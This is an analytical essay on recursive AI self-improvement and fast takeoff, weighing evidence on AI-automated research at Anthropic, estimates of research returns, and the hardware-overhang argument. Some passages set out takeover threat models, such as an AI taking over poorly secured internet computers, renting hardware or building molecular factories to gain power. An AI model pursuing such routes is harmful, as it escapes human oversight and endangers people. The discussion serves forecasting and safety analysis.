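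A later stage of training uses simulated jobs. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a human expert prepares documents, spreadsheets and success criteria so that an AI can practise. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises, and AI agents can now help make them. Training on them produces a model that is better at these jobs, which the company can then use to work on the next model.

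A laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, so the tasks that people still do limit how fast the research goes. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the last tenth, the work would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, it already applies at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

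### How much of the loop runs today

AI companies have good evidence that AI does a lot of their research work, but weaker evidence about how much faster this makes them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code does not always mean better code.

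Choosing what to do next is closer to research itself. Anthropic compared its model Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gave a broader measure. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried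 out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. To "lead" a task, Claude had to do most of it from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The 26 per cent figure may be biased because Claude was grading Claude. The rise since February is probably more reliable, provided that Anthropic graded both months in the same way, because a constant bias would affect both. Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of speed. If Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and did nothing for the other 74 per cent, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

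METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured speed more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its researchers interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

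Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

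This is the best evidence so far that the loop is running, but it has several weaknesses. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Ord also observed that progress in AI can look exponential on one natural scale and linear on another, so calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index represents as much progress today as in 2024.

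Outsiders also can't check most of the case. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is also much easier to see in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz conceded that the public models alone would fit a single sudden jump with no other change of pace.

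Salvaggio and invertedpassion both noted that the report came out shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, when signs of rapid progress would be worth a lot of money. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. If anything, Anthropic's public statement understated the speedup, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was exaggerating for investors.

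### Critics of the loop

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People had devised every major new design of 2023–2025, and the laws relating computing power to performance had held, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. El Louadi also argued that if AI were automating its own progress, each improvement should cost less than the last. Instead, annual spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

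The two sets of figures are less damaging than they look. Exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. El Louadi's supposedly observed line of progress was calculated by putting the growth in computing power into a known scaling law, so it could not have shown an acceleration caused by AI research, even if there had been one.

The claim of zero instances is much stronger. Anthropic's figures support it, since Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. But Good's claim was about machines that far surpass people at designing machines, and none existed in 2025, so the lack of instances does not refute it. El Louadi also wrote before the 2026 measurements, which suggest that the loop can speed up research while people are still part of it.

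In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, but objected that this feedback loop is too weak. He estimated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size, his estimate means that each improvement leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At a fifth, the gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, so the loop would add a quarter to the progress people make and would die out without them. Naam still expected very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and admitted that he could easily be wrong, as forecasters of AI have often been.

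The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the opposing case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Patel argued that AI research is surprisingly similar. A company can test whether a new training method works without understanding why, so an AI could achieve a great deal by trying and combining thousands of existing ideas, without inventing new theory. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that the hard part is deciding what to measure, because an AI can learn to score well on a badly chosen test without becoming more capable. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is easy to check, but it is less clear that improving on it leads to an AI that knows which research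 is worth doing.

In September, Naam argued partly from the absence of any signs of acceleration. METR's November report seriously weakens that step, but does much less to weaken his claim that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. AI may have nearly doubled Anthropic's speed while the company still depended on a growing supply of chips. Testing whether the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself would require holding such outside inputs fixed, which no leading company has been willing to try.

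## How large the returns to intelligence are

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. High returns to intelligence are the other half of the hard core, but the phrase can mean two things. The research return is how much better AI gets for a given amount of work on improving it. The practical return is how much more a smarter system can achieve outside AI research.

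Either the research return or the practical return can be high while the other is low. An AI that soon ran out of ways to improve itself might still solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century. Another might become far more intelligent than any human within a year but still have to wait ten years for the results of a drug trial. Fast takeoff is a claim about how quickly AI improves, so it requires only a high research return. Scenarios in which an AI takes control of the physical world also require a high practical return.

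### Multiplication, proportionality and recalcitrance

Yudkowsky's factor k, which he took from reactor physics, was an early attempt to quantify the research return. He gave an argument for each of three cases.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that put work w into improving itself might then gain only log(w). If w is a million, the gain is about 13.8. Adding that gain to w leaves its logarithm at about 13.8, so the second round achieves practically nothing. In the accompanying scenario, engineers can build an AI as clever as John von Neumann, but it costs more than human workers, and a million copies do little more than one.

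If k is just above 1, the result is combustion. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. An economy of clever machines might grow the same way, but faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.

He argued that k is well above 1 because an AI can improve the researcher as well as the tools. People got large returns from agriculture, science and computers without that advantage, so an AI's growth should be much steeper than theirs.

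k and the modern r are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse because 1 is the critical value for both. A chain reaction with a constant k of 1.1 grows exponentially, and so does one with a constant k of 2, only faster. Both correspond to an r of exactly 1.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar claim in 2010, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI can design a successor 10 per cent smarter, the AI produced after 25 rounds is more than ten times as smart as the first. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person nothing of importance.

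In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) found two faults in this example. It comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the returns many rounds later. It also switches from intelligence to design ability, which are different, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis might be the most promising way to resist the argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of his 27 commentators concentrated on it.

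Bostrom's version is a ratio:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then dI/dt is proportional to I², and in his example intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

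This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because it means that constant effort keeps doubling intelligence at regular intervals forever, so ideas never get harder to find. In modern terms, r is infinite. Bostrom defended the assumption by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and advances in software. Thorstad replied that the effort had been far from constant. He cited a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

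### From r to a timetable

The advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the usual threshold of r = 1 to a case where AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

The same assumptions show how long each doubling of software efficiency takes compared with the last:

1. By definition, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. So doubling efficiency means multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
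2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Twelve doublings make the software 4,096 times as efficient. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and all twelve take about 20 months. If r is 1.07, each takes about 96 per cent as long, and all twelve take 57 months. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, and all twelve take 50 years.

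An r of 1.07 is technically enough for an explosion, but the progress would still take nearly five years, not much less than the six it would take without acceleration. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to make takeoff fast. The speed also depends on how far r is above 1, how long the first doubling takes and whether r stays constant.

The formula also assumes that AI researchers working in parallel never duplicate one another's work. Ord's exponent λ allows for duplication, which changes the factor to 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). When r = 2, setting λ to one half increases the time from 20 months to 33.

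### Evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was the fossil record. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

He anticipated the objection that anyone can pick three fossils whose dates fit the argument, so he gave other arguments too. He noted that a human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made brains more efficient, hominids could have evolved smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used. He also drew on population genetics. A mutation that raises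 fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population. If the benefit of each improvement had shrunk to almost nothing, most improvements would have disappeared and brains would have stopped evolving.

These are decent arguments against steeply diminishing returns, but they support a much weaker conclusion than an explosion. Yudkowsky described intelligence as rising in a straight line, or somewhat faster, as selection accumulated. If the line is straight, intelligence is proportional to cumulative effort. If the AI's own intelligence also supplies the effort, then dI/dt is proportional to I, which is exponential growth with r at exactly 1. An explosion requires intelligence to rise faster than a straight line, and Yudkowsky accepted that stronger selection on brains could account for all of the extra rise.

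He could reply that research ability may rise much faster than intelligence, so that a slightly better brain makes a far better scientist. That would raise r, but we cannot tell from fossils whether it is true. Engineers may also face quite different problems from those natural selection overcame, and Yudkowsky thought the two curves almost certainly differ.

### Do harder ideas prevent an explosion?

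Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Thorstad argued that intelligent machines cannot avoid this pattern, because the problems themselves get harder, regardless of who is working on them.

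The last point seems right, and modern models of takeoff build it in. The key question is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says that falling research productivity seems to "severely undercut" forecasts of explosive growth from self-reinforcing research. But it also cites a reply by economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still explode if returns diminish slowly enough.

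If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, in line with Moore's law, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort grew 18-fold over that period, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was roughly 5. Transistor counts are not AI software, so this does not estimate r for AI. But Moore's law, which Thorstad used as an example against Bostrom, shows that r can be well above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find.

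His other objections are harder to answer with a single number. He argued that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth often flattens out. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026 and the population is a little over eight billion, which should trouble anyone who makes forecasts by extending a curve with a vertical asymptote.

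However, Thorstad was arguing against the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed mice. AI could advance too fast for institutions to keep up well before that. His objection is therefore weaker against fast takeoff than against the singularity hypothesis. It still has some force, because bottlenecks or physical limits might halt the process after two doublings instead of twelve, and this couldn't be predicted from an r estimated from past progress.

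Thorstad also doubted that intelligence grows as fast as the quantities engineers measure. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cited a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling.

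Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, though. Under the usual chess rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Also, r counts doublings of efficiency, not intelligence. This answers the objection but leaves a gap in the case for fast takeoff, because a software explosion might only be what Ord calls a labour explosion, which produces more AI researchers but no cleverer ones.

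### What the estimates of r show

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency in some field by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson used this method in their Forethought paper and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson later studied computer vision with Thomas Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered both vision and language models.

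*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collected these figures and added a new one. The last column of the table applies the doubling-time formula to them, again assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Time for twelve doublings at the central r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 | 15 months to 6 years across the range |
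| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 41 months |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Nearly 15 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 21 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 37 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 57 months |

Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1, which mildly supports the fast-takeoff view, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. Depending on the central estimate used, the same progress takes from under two years to nearly fifteen, and the ranges around those estimates widen the spread further.

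Ho and Whitfill attributed the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, since earlier studies had relied on flawed data and models. For example, the measured growth of research effort depends heavily on what counts as effort. Tadepalli used the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23 per cent a year, and using that figure would raise Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 4.4. Counting the computing power spent on experiments as well as leading companies' staff would lower it to about 0.8.

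### Why one return may not be enough

Most of these estimates treat AI research as a single pool of labour, in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, who works at GovAI, objected that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

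Tadepalli therefore separated capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks quickly, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. An explosion needs the returns on both to exceed 1.

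Efficiency returns are close to the usual r. Tadepalli combined four estimates of progress and concluded that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, this is a growth rate of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for research staff. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimated it indirectly:

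1. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46 per cent of this growth. The rest comes from more computing power, which a software explosion would not have.
3. The time that people took over 96 of METR's tasks suggests how research work divides between short tasks and long ones. On this basis, each doubling of the time horizon hands about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work to AI.
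4. Research tasks depend on one another, so shrinking the human share raises the limit that human work places on the total. Each doubling of research effort raises that limit about elevenfold.

Elevenfold is about 3.45 doublings, so the capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The third step is shaky because it depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had used the 27 tasks that took more than one hour, the capability return would have been about 1.4, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

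Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs picked at random from plausible ranges. The capability return exceeded 1 in 85 per cent of them and the efficiency return in 56 per cent. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent, and only those simulations produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warned against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise probability.

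The more dependable finding is that efficiency is probably the limiting factor. It had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The sources also disagree most about efficiency progress. One estimate, based on the falling price of running openly available models, is that AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, is a gain of about 9 per cent a year. Used alone, the first would give an efficiency return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

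Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which probably makes an intelligence explosion look easier than it is. It also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only a more efficient worker, which may make an explosion look harder than it is.

Even if the simulations are taken at face value, not all of the 49 per cent that produced an explosion produced a fast takeoff. In the median simulation, the lower of the two returns was 0.99, so many of the explosions must have been only just self-sustaining. Under the simple doubling-time formula, twelve doublings take 17 months at one end of Tadepalli's efficiency interval and nearly ten thousand years at the other. These data don't justify confidence that r is high enough for a fast takeoff, or that it is too low for one.

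### What a smarter system can do in the world

In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the practical return to intelligence is enormous. An AI works out how proteins fold and has laboratories make the proteins it designs, which some offered to deliver within 72 hours. It then builds molecular factories, which would soon give it much faster processors. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI had such nanotechnology, what happened next would depend mainly on its goals.

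AlphaFold accomplished the first step, protein structure prediction, in a different way. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment. In a blind international test in 2020, its predictions for most of the proteins were about as accurate as experimental results. AlphaFold, which could not write a computer program, had largely solved the problem for single proteins.

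So protein structure prediction took far less general intelligence than the scenario suggests, and solving it brought less power. Biologists have used AlphaFold's predictions for years, but nobody has built Yudkowsky's molecular factories. Designing a new machine out of proteins and getting it to work takes much more than knowing the shape of an existing protein.

This is evidence against treating protein structure prediction as a sign that an AI is close to great physical power. It doesn't refute the claim that a superhuman AI could get from proteins to nanotechnology quickly, because no such AI has tried. Yudkowsky also allowed for other routes, such as using atomic-force microscopes to build small structures that build more of themselves. His defenders can therefore replace the protein step without changing the hard core. By Lakatos's standard, that repair would achieve little unless it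 came with a new, testable prediction.

Yudkowsky's more general reason for expecting a high practical return was that human science wastes most of its brainpower. Scientists spend years learning what other people already know, they sleep, they can share ideas only through speech and writing, and most people aren't scientists. An AI that could copy its best researcher would avoid nearly all of this waste. The argument is persuasive for work that is mainly thinking.

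Mathematics is that kind of work, and the results of 2026 strongly support him there. Patel recalled that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 a leading model could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 it had produced hundreds of important results, including OpenAI's 88-hour solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. An OpenAI model also settled an old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

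AI has done best on tasks where the question is already clear and the answer is easy to check, such as finding a counterexample to a conjecture. Ord saw very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Both points can be true, since the practical return on solving well-defined problems is already very high, but the return on deciding which problems are worth solving is still largely unknown.

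Results come more slowly when a problem requires physical experiments. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a protein design that works the first time takes three days to arrive. At that rate, a design that needs a hundred successive rounds of testing takes 300 days, however quickly the AI thinks between deliveries. In such fields, the practical return to intelligence depends largely on how many experiments a better thinker can skip or run at the same time. AI's success at proving theorems is therefore weak evidence about its success at developing drugs, since proofs need no experiments and new drugs still have to go through trials in patients.

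AI research lies between the two. It needs experiments, but they run on computers and many give a clear score. Patel supported the view that AI could achieve a great deal in this field by combining existing ideas. He cited the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2015 instead of 2017. Many researchers had already identified its central idea, a mechanism called attention.

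If Douglas is right, an AI that quickly tried out combinations of existing ideas might have saved the field two years. There may be many more overlooked combinations, which would make the first doublings of a takeoff quick. But these combinations are also Thorstad's easy fish, and r could fall below 1 once AI had found them.

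## The assumption of a hardware overhang

However high the research return is, the amount of research AI does at the start depends on how many copies of it can run and how fast, which in turn depends on the computers available when it arrives. Early advocates of fast takeoff expected a large surplus of computers.

Proponents of the fast-takeoff view reasoned that hardware improves steadily and software doesn't. Chips had been getting cheaper at a fairly regular rate for decades, while the key idea for making a machine think might come next year or in fifty years. Suppose that a million dollars' worth of computers is just enough to run one human-level AI, but nobody knows how to write the program. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the program arrives 15 years later, a million dollars will buy enough computers to run 1,024 copies. If it arrives after 30 years, the same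 money will buy enough to run about a million copies.

An AI could also use the surplus hardware to think faster. In 2008 Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, some 20 million times slower than the processors of the time. He suspected that a mid-sized cluster of computers, properly programmed, could think much faster than a person. He also imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI might rent much more hardware or take over poorly secured computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, it would need five years instead of fifty.

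### Why a late breakthrough would be sharper

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) uses the overhang to make an argument about timing. It starts from a forecast by several AI researchers and commentators that cheap hardware will soon match the human brain, that the software will follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, because people could have a fast enough computer and still not know how to program a mind.

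In Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the speed of the intelligence explosion depends on whether hardware or software holds AI back. If the critics are right and hardware is the limit, researchers will build human-level AI about as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The first one will take up something like the largest machine of its day, leaving little computing power for more copies, and the explosion can at first go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have gone on improving long after it was good enough, so whoever finds the software can run many copies at once, and the explosion can be sudden.

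People who are optimistic about software should expect an early, gentle takeoff, and people who are pessimistic about it should expect a late, sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. If he was right, slow progress in AI is less reassuring than it might seem, because a late takeoff would probably be sharp.

Sandberg's evidence favoured the late, sharp version. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suggested that the missing ideas depended on experiments that had to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

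Salamon (2011), then at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser used the argument in a 2012 paper, calling the surplus hardware a "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, went furthest, arguing that AIs copied across the spare hardware might soon outnumber people and think thousands or millions of times faster.

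Bostrom was more careful in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*. He thought a project that had just reached human level might easily buy several orders of magnitude more computing power, and that custom chips might add one or two more. But he noted that the gain depended on how much hardware the project already used. A program that ran on a PC could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that needed a supercomputer would cost far more to scale.

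### Where the spare hardware went

AI development turned out to fit the supercomputer case, since developers trained their leading models on the largest clusters they could get and kept buying bigger ones. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that, at cloud rental prices, the cost of training models that were among the ten most compute-intensive of their time had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent interval 2.1 to 3.1). At that rate, costs rise almost a hundredfold in five years. Developers would have had no reason to pay so much for more hardware if they already had more than they knew how to use. By 2026 both chips and memory were scarce.

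In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also described a "content overhang", in which an AI with the understanding of a ten-year-old reads the whole Library of Congress within weeks and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, a commenter asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The commenter also thought that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project will already be using a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. As the commenter expected, language models learned from much of the internet, using enormous amounts of computing power, well before they could do a researcher's job.

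Another participant replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike ordinary machine learning that it wouldn't work until it suddenly did. That would preserve the overhang, but the same participant admitted that the sudden jump would then need an explanation. The overhang was meant to help explain why takeoff would be sudden, and it can't do that if it depends on another sudden jump.

Some evidence points the other way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, cites an estimate that all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year. It notes that the computing power not devoted to AI training was substantially larger than what Google had used to train Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of 2023. So one training run took up only a small part of the world's hardware. But most of the rest wasn't idle. According to *Computing Power and the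 Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI computing power goes to running models rather than training them. Frontier models are also too large to run efficiently at scale on typical household computers, which would make it harder for an AI to spread across the internet by taking them over.

The original premise combines a conditional claim with a forecast, and all this counts against only the forecast. The conditional claim is that if the software comes long after the hardware is good enough, a great deal of hardware will already be available to run it. This is close to a truism, and its condition has not been met. The forecast was that the software would come long after the hardware. It looks wrong for the kind of AI that companies are building, because they found better software largely by using more hardware. Nobody can be certain until human-level AI exists, but if it comes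 from anything like today's methods, there won't be decades' worth of unused chips to run it on.

A very different method could still revive the original version. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a modern data centre needs as much electricity as a small city, while a person needs about as much as a large light bulb. At 100 watts per person, a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million people. If software alone could close that gap, today's chips would be a very large overhang. But the chips themselves must account for some of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

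According to the same page, AI might find the better algorithms itself, so that one AI filling much of the world's hardware soon becomes a thousand faster ones. This could happen, but it is the software intelligence explosion again and depends on the same research return, so it isn't a separate reason to expect a fast takeoff.

### From training a model to running it

The more important revision starts from a gap in the argument for gentle takeoffs. Sandberg expected that a project with barely enough computing power for its first human-level AI would have little left to run more copies. That would be true if building an AI took about as much computing power as running one, but training a modern model takes vastly more, and the cluster is available to run copies once training ends. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a shortage of hardware for building AIs therefore leads to a surplus for running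 them.

The size of this surplus is fairly easy to estimate. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it uses each of its N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes about 2N operations per token. Training also requires calculating how to change each parameter, which takes about 4N more per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

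Suppose that a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days:

1. Training takes 6N × 15 trillion, or 90 trillion × N, operations.
2. In the next 100 days the cluster can perform the same number of operations again. At 2N per token, that is enough for 45 trillion tokens.
3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the cluster can process about 5.2 million tokens a second.
4. If each copy of the model works at 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 520,000 copies.

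Model size, N, cancels out, so the number of copies depends only on how much text the model trained on, how long training took and how fast each copy runs. Ten tokens a second is about three times the speed of ordinary speech. The copies can also run around the clock, so if each did as much in an hour as a human researcher, together they would do the work of about 2.2 million people on forty-hour weeks.

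Other estimates are higher. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expected that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he knows more about such clusters than most people, but he also has a commercial interest in them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* gives a much higher figure still, estimating that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. By comparison, half a million copies running for 100 days comes to about 140,000 copy-years, less than a thousandth as much. The Cold Takes figure rests on a forecast in which training takes far more computing power relative to running, and its exact value deserves little weight.

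### What the copy count leaves out

The estimate counts every token as useful work. Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and an AI working on a research problem also has to read code, papers and experimental results. If a copy needs 100 tokens a second to keep up with a person, the cluster can run only a tenth as many copies as estimated.

Memory is another constraint. During training, a chip can process a large amount of text at once. A model that is writing has to produce one token before it can start the next, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory each time. When many copies run together, one fetch can serve all of them, but each copy also needs its own memory for the text it is working on, which grows with the length of the text. Chips can therefore spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. This also limits how much a company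 can speed up each copy by running fewer of them. In theory the cluster could run 5,200 copies at 1,000 tokens a second, but the hardware may not be able to run any single copy that fast.

A company that gave its whole cluster to AI researchers would have no computing power left to serve customers and would have to delay training its next model. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman makes the related point that some of the gains come from using computing power to train larger AIs instead of running more copies of the existing one. Bostrom expected that in a competitive market, investors would bid up the price of hardware until running one more copy cost about as much as that copy could earn.

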